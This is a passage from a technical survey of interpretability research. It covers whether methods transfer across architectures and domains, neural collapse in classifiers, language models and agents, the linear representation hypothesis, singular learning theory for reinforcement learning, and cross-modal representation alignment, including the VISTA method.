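Steering used the same arithmetic on a pair of maze inputs that differed only in the cheese and on a pair of contrasting text prompts. The technique has since been used on agents again, in the 2024 Sokoban study, where the edits were based partly on steering in language models.

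### Is it the domain or the architecture?

Vi-CD and the Leela studies applied existing methods to a new domain but still studied transformers. The models therefore still had attention heads, and in Vi-CD the residual stream was still a plain sum. Most of the effort went into creating the corrupted input.

Paulo and colleagues instead kept the domain and changed the architecture, using Mamba and RWKV, recurrent language models that perform as well as transformers of the same size. Such an experiment can reuse the same contrasting prompts because the domain hasn't changed. Most of the methods still worked, which suggests that they don't depend on attention. The researchers also improved some of them by using the recurrent models' compressed state, perhaps because it gives a single place to read or edit.

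They read predictions from middle layers with the tuned lens, which trains a small translator for each layer so that its output matches the network's final prediction as closely as possible. This helps if the layers store information in different formats, but it would have been a poor choice for Leela's forgotten puzzles. The discovery there was that a middle layer disagreed with the final output, and the tuned lens's training penalises any such disagreement.

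Leela needs a repaired logit lens because of how its architecture handles normalisation, so a language model built the same way would need the same repair. A chess network built like a modern language model would not need it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, which has no memory, to play Sokoban, so it can be compared with the recurrent network on the same game. A probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 84.5% on the ResNet, close to the 86.4% for the recurrent network, although the ResNet's test levels were easier. The method and the basic finding of a long-range plan both carried over. But the ResNet rebuilds its plan from scratch at every move, so the plan doesn't improve with extra time and the agent gains nothing by walking in circles.

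## Do theories of representation hold in all three domains?

Some theories predict how a well-trained network will arrange its activations, whatever its data. One of them, neural collapse, describes image classifiers well. It occurs only partly in language models, and whether it occurs in agents depends on how one defines a class. Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders are based on another theory, that features are directions in activation space. This holds for many but not all features in language models, and researchers have tested it less on vision models and hardly at all on agents.

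### Neural collapse in image classifiers

In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described what happens when an image classifier continues training after it has stopped making mistakes on its training images. They looked at the last layer of activations before the category scores and averaged these over all the images in a class, which gives the class mean. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) lists four properties that develop together:

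1. The activations for all images in a class converge on the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
3. The final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with the mean of that class.
4. The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

The second property fixes the angle exactly. Let $m_1,\dots,m_K$ be the centred class means, scaled to length 1. They sum to zero because they are equally long and measured from their own average. If every pair has the same cosine $c$, then

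$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_i m_i \Big\rVert^2 = K + K(K-1)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/2, so the means are 120° apart. With a thousand classes, it is about −0.001, so the means are almost at right angles. No arrangement separates the classes better, because the squared length of a sum of vectors cannot be negative, and so the average cosine between pairs of $K$ unit vectors is at least $-1/(K-1)$.

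Researchers could use collapse to help decide where to look. In a fully collapsed layer, all training images in a class have the same activations, so a probe could recover a photograph's category but not the colour of its background.

### Why language models cannot fully collapse

Predicting the next token is also classification, with one class per token in the vocabulary. But *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which collapse is expected, and language modelling violates all of them.

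The most basic requirement is that the space has enough dimensions for the means. Their dot products form a $K\times K$ matrix with 1 on the diagonal and $c$ everywhere else. One eigenvalue is $1+(K-1)c = 0$ and the other $K-1$ are all $1-c$, which is positive, so the means span exactly $K-1$ dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768, so it can fit at most 769 equally spaced means, far fewer than the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary.

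The classes should also be the same size, but some words are far more common than others. In TinyStories, the collection of simple children's stories that Wu and Papyan used, a token occurs about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000. Each input should have one right answer, but over half the sequences begin with "Once upon a time" and only three-quarters of those continue with a comma, so the same activations have to serve several classes. Finally, training should continue well past zero error. This ambiguity makes zero error unreachable, and most language models see their data only a few times.

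Wu and Papyan therefore measured how far models move towards collapse. They trained 230 small transformers, with 1 to 12 layers and widths from 64 to 1,024. They replaced the requirement of equal angles with the requirement that the means spread evenly over a sphere, which is possible in any number of dimensions. They also added a weaker version of the third property, in which the weights may be misaligned with the means as long as they are about equally misaligned for every token.

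To separate collapse from model size, they trained 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of the training data. The last two columns show how much of the variation in the copies' validation loss each property accounts for, and how likely a correlation that strong would be by chance.

| Property | Does it develop with size and training? | $R^2$ at fixed size | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
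| Activations gather around their class mean | Yes | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Means equally long | Somewhat | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Means at equal angles | Unclear | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Means spread evenly over a sphere | Yes | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Weights line up with means | No | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Weights equally out of line for all tokens | Yes | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Decision matches the nearest mean | Yes | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

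The result for angles is unclear because two measures disagree. As models grew, the average cosine between means fell towards zero, but the cosines varied more relative to their average. Wu and Papyan suggest that the overlap becomes concentrated in certain pairs of tokens. That may be right, but they measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the average, which rises automatically as the average approaches zero.

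With seven tests, a cautious threshold for $p$ would be about 0.007, which three of the properties meet. One of the three, the alignment of weights and means, did not develop with size. The evidence that collapse goes with better prediction is therefore reasonable for this model, a two-layer network trained for one epoch, but extending it to large language models would be risky. The version of the theory that carries over best, an even spread over a sphere, is also the most relaxed.

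### Agents with a short list of actions

An agent that picks from a few actions resembles a classifier, with the best action in each state as the class. Full collapse with four actions needs only three dimensions, so the limit on dimensions that rules it out in language models doesn't apply.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, built a tiny gridworld that meets the remaining conditions. The agent visits every state equally often, and each action is the best one in the same number of states. The policy network collapsed as the theory predicts, and so did one trained on a car-racing game with discrete controls, but networks trained on Breakout and Pong did not. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to incomplete exploration and to some actions being best in more states than others, much as some words are more common than others. They reported only the final layer's weights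 for the two Atari games, so the activations may still cluster by action even though the weights are not evenly spaced.

They then fixed the final layer in the ideal arrangement and trained only the layers before it. Agents generally learned faster and earned more reward in tests on over ten environments. They also proved that, in a simplified model where each state's activations can take any value, fixing the layer this way means the activations must collapse, however unbalanced the states are. An agent with this fixed layer would be easier to interpret, but its geometry would come from the designer rather than the task.

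### Finding classes in continuous control

A robot arm that outputs continuous movements has no predefined classes. Qi, Yin and Yang (2024), in *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, looked for classes in policies that imitate expert demonstrations. In these policies, an encoder turns camera images into a vector and a decoder turns the vector into movements. In the game Lunar Lander, which has four discrete actions, the encoder's vectors clustered by action and came close to full collapse.

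Their main task was pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. Grouping the samples by similar movements revealed no collapse. Qi and colleagues then reasoned that the encoder must give the decoder information about where the block has to go, which they described by the target's position relative to the block, $(x, y, \theta)$, where $\theta$ is the rotation needed. The signs of the three numbers give eight classes, such as "left, up and clockwise". During training, the spread within each of these classes shrank, and the class means became more equal in length and in the angles between them. The same happened when a simulated arm stacked blocks.

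A trend towards equal angles between class means suggests that the encoder does more than copy the position. Suppose it simply stored $x$, $y$ and $\theta$ along three perpendicular directions on equal scales. The eight class means would then sit at the corners of a cube, and the cosine between any two would be 1/3, −1/3 or −1, whereas collapse requires −1/7 for every pair.

Qi and colleagues also used the finding to improve policies. With only 100 demonstrations, the clusters were weaker and the policy performed worse, so they first trained the encoder to form the clusters, then trained the whole policy as usual. The share of the target that the block covered at the end rose from 0.42 to 0.72 for a block shaped like an O, from 0.20 to 0.36 for an R, from 0.39 to 0.50 for a B and from 0.24 to 0.35 for a T. On a real robot arm, successes rose from 5 to 8 out of 10 on a clear table and from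 6 to 9 out of 10 on a cluttered one.

These gains are encouraging, but the extra training step needs the true position of the block, which the ordinary policy never receives. Some of the improvement may come from that information rather than from the geometry. Clustering also does not guarantee a good policy, since models with a weaker type of decoder clustered in much the same way and performed poorly. Qi and colleagues leave the study of reward-trained policies to future work.

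### When collapse does harm

Regression, which means predicting continuous numbers, has its own version of collapse. If a network outputs $n$ numbers, its last-layer activations settle into an $n$-dimensional flat subspace, even though the layer may have hundreds of dimensions. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate expert control of simulated robots. Unlike in classification, the more collapsed networks made larger errors on new data in all five locomotion tasks.

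Collapse does harm even though an $n$-dimensional subspace should be enough for $n$ outputs. Dong and colleagues found that the activations of collapsed networks lie on a curved surface that fills only part of the subspace. The surface's number of dimensions (its intrinsic dimension) can be lower than that of the correct outputs. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, needs six joint torques per step, and the expert's torques have an intrinsic dimension of about 5.3. In one collapsed network, the activations had an intrinsic dimension of only 3.6. Such a network cannot produce all the right torques, because its output layer cannot increase the intrinsic dimension of the activations.

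The main cause of collapse was weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, though dropout and extra layers could also produce it. A higher intrinsic dimension in the activations always accompanied lower error when clean data was plentiful. But when data was scarce or noisy, the best networks roughly matched the dimension of the correct outputs, probably because the others used their spare dimensions to memorise noise. Because weight decay also changes other things about a network, Dong and colleagues treat the dimension as a warning sign and don't claim that adjusting it directly would help.

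Their results concern a different layer from those on pushing blocks, so the two need not conflict. Qi and colleagues measured the encoder's output, which a complicated decoder still has to process, and continued training the encoder afterwards. If the encoder had collapsed completely onto eight points, its output could indicate that the block must go left but not how far. Partial clustering by direction can help a policy, while losing dimensions just before the output probably hurts it.

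### What does it mean for a feature to be linear?

The assumption that features are directions is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, with several different meanings. The strong version holds that all features are linear directions, and the weak version that some are. Another formulation is that pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", differ along a shared direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

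The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent every feature as a single direction, is false. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions, and recurrent networks can encode a token's position by magnitude instead of direction. The weak form claims only that many features are linear, and it is almost impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of those features.

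Lee and colleagues therefore argue that the claim is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. If $h(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $y(x)$ the true value of the feature and $\ell$ a measure of error, the feature is linear there if some matrix $W$ and vector $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs and $\varepsilon$ an error limit set in advance. Whether the network uses the feature is a separate claim, which requires an intervention.

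In a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, the accuracy of linear probes depended on how the feature was defined. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the colours would have concluded that the network stored the board in a non-linear way.

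### Reading a feature and writing it

A direction that reads a feature well may be the wrong one for changing it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often merge. Linear representation means that the activation $h$ is a sum $\sum_i z_i a_i$, where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its direction. Linear accessibility means that a probe vector $b_i$ recovers the strength, with $b_i\cdot h \approx z_i$.

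For example, let "cat" have the direction $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and "happy" the direction $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The probes $b_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1.25)$ read both features perfectly, since each is at right angles to the other feature's direction. Adding $a_1$ to the activations raises "cat" by 1 and doesn't change "happy". Adding the probe vector $b_1$ raises "cat" by about 1.56 and lowers "happy" by about 0.94. This is one possible reason steering along an accurate probe can fail in any domain.

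The two claims also require different numbers of dimensions. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a non-linear decoder can recover them from about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need close to $k^2\log m$. Both formulas allow far more features than dimensions, which supports superposition, but the requirement for linear probes grows faster as more features are active. Sparse autoencoders on the image model CLIP had roughly ten times as many active features per patch as comparable ones on GPT-2 had per token. If those counts reflect the networks themselves, linear access would take around a hundred times as many dimensions on images as on text, compared with about ten times for a non-linear decoder. The bounds cover every possible combination of $k$ features, but real inputs contain only some of these combinations, so actual networks may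 need fewer dimensions.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) draw a similar distinction by a different argument in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They ask which changes to a network's internal coordinates leave its behaviour the same, because a claim about the network should remain true under those changes. In a transformer's attention layers, doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key preserves the dot product between each query and key, but changes the angle between two keys. Whether two concepts have perpendicular key vectors therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, whether the tokens are words or image patches. This also complicates any comparison between the features of image and text models.

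### How the data shape the geometry

In the original account of superposition, overlap between features is noise that the network has to filter out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that overlap can be useful when features tend to occur together. In a small autoencoder like the one that introduced superposition, the reconstruction of feature $i$ is

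$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ its strength and $b_i$ a bias. The sum over $j$ is the overlap. Suppose two features always appear together and share one dimension, each with a weight of $\sqrt{1/2}$. When both have strength 1, each supplies half of its own reconstruction and half of the other's. The result is perfect, with half the total squared weight that two separate directions would need. Training with weight decay therefore favours such arrangements.

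To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, then trained autoencoders to compress these lists. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay. The months formed a circle, as they do in real language models, and seasonal words such as "Christmas" lay close to the months they usually appear with. A statistical analysis of which months occur together in the text produces the same circle, so the network could form it without any concept of a calendar.

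If co-occurrence shapes the geometry, we shouldn't expect features to be arranged the same way in every domain. Photographs have their own regularities, and the CoinRun agent nearly always saw the coin next to the end wall. Its network may therefore represent the coin and the wall with overlapping directions, which would make them hard to separate with a probe or a sparse autoencoder. This is still a prediction, because Prieto and colleagues studied autoencoders of word lists, and no one appears to have run the equivalent experiment on an agent's observations.

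### Tests on images and agents

Linear probes find many properties in image models. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which linear decoders read attributes such as an object's size or position from a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with accuracy well above chance. They also cite a counterexample in which the image model DINOv2 represented handwritten digits by their closeness to certain central points, not by directions.

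A successful probe is weak evidence about how activations are arranged overall, because a property can be easy to read from them while accounting for very little of their variation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) applies a stricter test of whether the properties of a scene span the main directions of variation. The scenes are artificial, each generated from 32 known numbers and drawn in two visual styles. One version of DINOv3 fell between the study's simulated linear and non-linear cases. The structure that the two styles shared was concentrated in the network's top 32 to 64 directions.

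*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect linear features in some image models. Its argument is that a model that has learned from red squares and blue circles can reliably recognise a red circle only if colour and shape have perpendicular directions. The experiments train a linear probe for each concept and test it on combinations left out of training. The requirement applies only to models that generalise in this way, so others could store their concepts differently.

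Lee and colleagues' table of examples and counterexamples contains no agent trained from reward. The Othello network comes closest, but it learned to predict moves, not to win. The best evidence on agents is from Sokoban, where linear probes could predict several parts of the agent's plan. By the survey's definition, those features were linear to the extent that the probes were accurate. But only edits along the box-direction probes reliably changed the agent's behaviour, so those are the only probes with good evidence that the agent uses the directions they found.

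### Singular learning theory and agents

A different kind of theory concerns the order in which a network learns things. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. It measures the complexity of a solution by its local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which is low when many nearby settings work equally well. For example, the coefficient at zero is 1 for the error $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, but 1/2 for the error $w_1^2$, where the second weight makes no difference.

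Researchers had used the theory to study stages of learning in small language models. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended it to reinforcement learning by replacing the prediction error with regret $G$, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible. They also had to reweight the data, because an agent's experience comes from its own earlier policies. After $n$ episodes, an idealised Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

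$$nG + \lambda\log n$$

The first term grows faster, so a simple but flawed policy can be favored early and then replaced by a better one. If the better policy lowers the regret by 0.1 and raises $\lambda$ by 100, the switch comes when $n/\log n = 1000$, at about 9,100 episodes. Regret should therefore fall in sudden steps, with complexity rising at each step.

Elliott and colleagues tested this on an agent that moves a mouse through an empty grid to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner far more often than anywhere else. During training, the agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, picking up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 training runs, the average estimate of $\lambda$ rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third, while regret fell at each transition.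 During the last stage, the estimate slowly declined although the behaviour stayed the same, which suggests the network was finding a simpler way to compute the same policy.

An agent whose training stopped in the second stage would behave much like the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. The theory offers an explanation for such failures, since "go to the corner" is simpler than "find the cheese" and works nearly as well on most training levels.

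The support for the theory is still narrow. The proof covers an idealised learner, and its link to ordinary training by gradient descent is an open question. The proof also assumes that no episode can beat the best expected reward through luck, which holds in a deterministic grid but not in most games of chance. The experiments used one environment, and for the 25 runs the researchers chose the settings that most often produced both transitions. In language models, researchers have estimated the coefficient for separate parts of the network and found that attention heads took on different roles during training. Elliott and colleagues propose doing the same for the layers of an agent, which might reveal internal changes that don't show in its behaviour.

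## Can one modality's features explain another's network?

A modality is a kind of input, such as images or text. Researchers have used a language model's labelled features to explain how it processes images, but this worked well only after they trained part of the system to make the features fit. Image and language models trained separately organise the same content in partly similar ways, but they agree more on broad categories than on fine distinctions. An explanation moved between them without further training will therefore probably lose much of its detail.

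### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, whatever their data, training objective or modality. A photograph and its caption record the same scene, so a network that learns enough from either should end up modelling the scene itself. The paper predicts that convergence will increase with scale, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and because a larger network is more likely to find the best representation. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things.

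One cannot compare two networks' activations entry by entry, because the networks have different widths and no common coordinates. One can compare which inputs each network places close together. Huh and colleagues did this with images from Wikipedia and their captions. For image-caption pair $i$, let $N^A_k(i)$ be the $k$ pairs whose images are nearest in the vision model, and $N^B_k(i)$ the $k$ pairs whose captions are nearest in the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score over $n$ pairs is

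$$s = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N^A_k(i)\cap N^B_k(i)\big|$$

Suppose $k = 2$ and one of the pairs shows a zebra. The vision model's nearest images are a horse and a striped deckchair, and the language model's nearest captions describe a horse and a giraffe. One of the two neighbours matches, so this pair contributes 0.5 to the average.

The better a language model predicted text, the more the nearest neighbours in its representations matched those in vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations.

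The other common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes in the whole arrangement of the inputs. For activations $u$ and $v$ from two networks, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(u,v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(u,v)\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(u)\rVert_F\,\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(v)\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each network has only one dimension, this is the squared correlation. Imagine that one model places two cats at 0 and 1, two buses at 10 and 11, and two pianos at 20 and 21, and that another model swaps the buses and the pianos. Every picture keeps its nearest neighbour, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ is a perfect 1. CKA is only 0.25.

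If the hypothesis held in full, reusing explanations would be easy. If two networks' representations have the same inner product for every pair of inputs, the representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection. A researcher could label one network's features, find that transformation and use it to apply the labels to the other network.

### Does the trend survive calibration?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger networks can look more similar when they are not. The first is that CKA is above zero even for unrelated activations, and this chance level grows with the network's width, meaning its number of dimensions, relative to the number of inputs. Some of the models had eight times as many dimensions as there were image-caption pairs. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score is $k/(n-1)$, about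 0.01 here, and does not depend on width.

The second reason is that deeper models have more chances of a lucky match. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 24-layer models give 576.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, then repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. If $\tau$ is a threshold that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

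$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

Calibration turns a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 into 0.20. Across 204 pairs of models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive to small distances showed no alignment, so the models agreed on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

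Shared neighbourhoods can still help someone who wants to reuse explanations. A feature that is active on a small group of similar images might have a counterpart that is active on their captions. But there would be no reason to expect the two features to have the same angles to all the others, so steering with a translated direction could change features that the original direction does not affect.

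The calibration may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the chance level of a maximum over layers rises with the effective number of dimensions in the activations, which can differ between small and large models. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, calibration did not reverse the trend. They conclude that global convergence is an open question, which seems fair.

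### What happens with millions of images?

The original comparison used only 1,024 image-caption pairs. In a set that small, two models may give a car the same nearest neighbour because there is only one other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the same queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pairs. The score for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with $k = 10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with $k = 1$.

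With more candidates, each model finds a closer match, but the two models judge closeness differently. The vision model might pick a car in the same pose, and the language model might pick a caption about the same make of car. Scores for two models of the same modality stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score for image and text also held steady when $k$ was kept at 1% of the collection's size.

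Shi and colleagues argue that the fall is at least partly due to scale, because ten neighbours among millions cover a much smaller distance than ten among a thousand. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion. The larger test measures finer distinctions, on which image and text models disagree far more than two image models do.

Short captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so missing information could explain the disagreement. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used a language model to help write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Alignment stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. By then, CKA between image and text models had reached 83% to 92% of the level between two vision models. A stricter measure, the rank correlation between all pairwise distances, had reached only 51% to 58%. Most of the agreement lay in a few main directions of variation.

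A label such as "car" is therefore more likely to transfer than "car seen from the left". This seriously limits the direct reuse of explanations, because the more specific label is often the one that explains a mistake.

### Do better captions restore the trend?

Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models and found that higher scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer came with the expected gains in alignment. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attributed part of this shortfall to the captions. They measured how the alignment of 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 varied with the language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

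| Captions | Correlation between MMLU score and alignment |
|---|---|
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to about a tenth of their length | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 |

The trend still holds with the shortened DOCCI captions, so clean and relevant text seems to matter more than length. Alignment also rose with scores on a science test but not on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, which have little to do with what things look like. All these tests used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so they support a trend in broad similarity and do not contradict the result from larger collections.

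On the cleaner datasets, the best image and text models scored just above 0.3. This was higher than CLIP's score, even though CLIP learned from matching images with captions. Two models of the same modality scored much higher, at about 0.5.

Herbst and colleagues found the similarity mainly in later layers, although the final layers never gave the highest score. About 100 dimensions captured most of it, while the language models have between 1,536 and 5,120. Features outside those dimensions may have no counterpart.

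In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) used a regression to predict one model's activations from the other's, and also found the best match in middle to late layers. Turning the photographs grey had no noticeable effect on alignment, but removing objects from them or scrambling the captions' words lowered it. Averaging the activations for several captions of the same image raised alignment, with little further gain beyond about ten captions.

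A likely reason is that each caption mentions some things and omits others. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats this as measurement noise:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{measured}} = \mathrm{CKA}^{*}\,A_{\text{image}}\,A_{\text{text}}$$

$\mathrm{CKA}^{*}$ is the alignment between the average representations of each scene, and the two factors, between 0 and 1, describe how reliably one image or caption represents that average. With a true alignment of 0.65, an image factor of 1 and a caption factor of 0.5, the measured value is about 0.33. Correction raised the CKA between DINOv2 and eleven language models from 0.27–0.52 to 0.64–0.67. It also changed some rankings. On video clips, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters beat every 7-billion-parameter model before correction but not afterwards, because its advantage came from representing different captions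 of the same clip similarly.

The corrected values for images are estimates because Kutlu's check of the method on those data did not reach the planned precision. The method did better on video, where it used two captions to predict, to within about 0.004, the alignment measured with 18 captions. Because CKA mainly reflects broad structure, a high corrected value does not show that the fine distinctions match.

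None of these measures can show whether a trained map could connect two networks, because a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes both which points are neighbours and the CKA score. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment by Merullo and colleagues in which one trained linear layer between a vision model and a language model was enough for the pair to caption images and answer questions about them.

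### Fitting image tokens to a text dictionary

Kravets and colleagues used such a map to apply a language model's labelled sparse autoencoder (SAE) to images. In their method, VISTA, a frozen vision encoder turns an image into 256 patch vectors. A linear projector maps these to tokens that a frozen language model can process along with a question. Training changes only the projector. Normally the loss $L_{\text{CE}}$ measures only how well the model predicts the right answer or description. VISTA adds a second term:

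$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e_\ell) - e_\ell\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $e_\ell$ denotes the image tokens' activations at layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{SAE}_\ell$ is the autoencoder trained on text at that layer, and $M$ is a set of layers, usually the first five. The new term penalises image tokens that the text autoencoder cannot reconstruct. Afterwards, a researcher can look up the existing labels of the features an image activates, without training or labelling a vision SAE.

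To test the labels, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active features at each layer and asked another language model whether at least one of their labels described something in the image. With the extra term, the rate of matches roughly tripled on average for DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, reaching 0.63 on ordinary photographs and 0.58 on a set of sketches, paintings and other artwork. The test is lenient because only one of the three labels has to match, and a broad label can pass.

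A label can also be correct for the image but wrong for the patch. Kravets and colleagues therefore checked how often the patch that most activated an object's feature was inside that object's bounding box.

| Vision encoder | With Gemma-2-2B | With Gemma-2-9B | With LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

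CLIP is the only one of the three encoders trained on captions, yet it did worst. Its training matches whole images with whole captions, which does little to keep information about a cat in the patches that show the cat.

### Did the labels control the output?

Kravets and colleagues then edited the tokens for one object in each of 100 photographs. To remove a cat, they subtracted the text feature for "cat" from its patches. To replace it, they added the feature for "dog". A description scored 2 if the edit worked and the rest was accurate, 1 if the edit worked but the model invented other details, and 0 if the edit failed. These are the average scores with Gemma-2-2B and with two SAEs trained on CLIP's own activations.

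| Method | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| DINOv2 without the extra loss term | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA with CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Vision SAE on whole-image CLIP vectors | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| Vision SAE on CLIP patches | 0.65 | 0.99 |

VISTA with DINOv2 beat the best vision SAE by 35% on removal and 47% on replacement, but it also used a different encoder. With CLIP, VISTA did worse than both vision SAEs. The results therefore show that text features can work well for steering when the encoder preserves objects' locations, but not that they are better than visual features.

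In 49 of the 100 photographs, removal eliminated the target but led the model to invent something else. After the researchers removed a cat from a couch, for example, the model described a person sitting there. Replacement caused this in fewer cases (28), probably because the new feature gives the model something definite to describe.

VISTA's alignment is partly a product of training, because the extra loss term trained the projector to produce tokens that fit the dictionary. Without that term, image tokens in the Gemma models fitted the text dictionary poorly in early layers and well only near the last layer. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, they did not fit at any depth. A researcher who applied LLaMA's text labels to a LLaMA-based model trained without the term would still get a list of active features, but most of the labels would have little to do with the image.

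VISTA therefore explains a model that its developers changed to make it explainable. It also covers only what happens to image tokens inside the language model, not how the vision encoder recognised the cat.

The change can lower performance. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the score on a perception benchmark fell from 942 to 881 and accuracy on questions about images fell from 43.5% to 42.1%, though the score on a test for invented objects improved slightly. I-JEPA's perception score fell further, from 907 to 719. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, most scores rose. Accuracy on the image questions with DINOv2, for example, rose from 41.0% to 51.6%. Kravets and colleagues suggest that small models have less spare capacity to meet the constraint. That may be part of the explanation, but CLIP also did worse on most measures with the larger Gemma-2-9B.

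### Training one dictionary for several models

Another approach is to train a new dictionary on several networks at once. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one with 6,144 features on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from images and captions) and an ImageNet classifier. The method converts one model's activations for an image into strengths of the shared features, then uses a second model's decoder to predict the second model's activations for the same image. If the prediction explains some of the variance, the models share at least some features. *SPARC* (2025) extends the idea to features shared between vision and language.

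Forcing every feature to be shared would hide real differences between the networks. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore gives each model a private dictionary in addition to the common one:

$$a_i \approx z_i^{\text{shared}}D^{\text{shared}} + z_i^{\text{private}}D_i^{\text{private}}$$

Here $a_i$ is model $i$'s activation after projection to a common width, each $z$ is a list of feature strengths, and each $D$ is a dictionary. A learned gate determines which features are shared. A researcher can look among the unshared features for what one model represents and the others do not.

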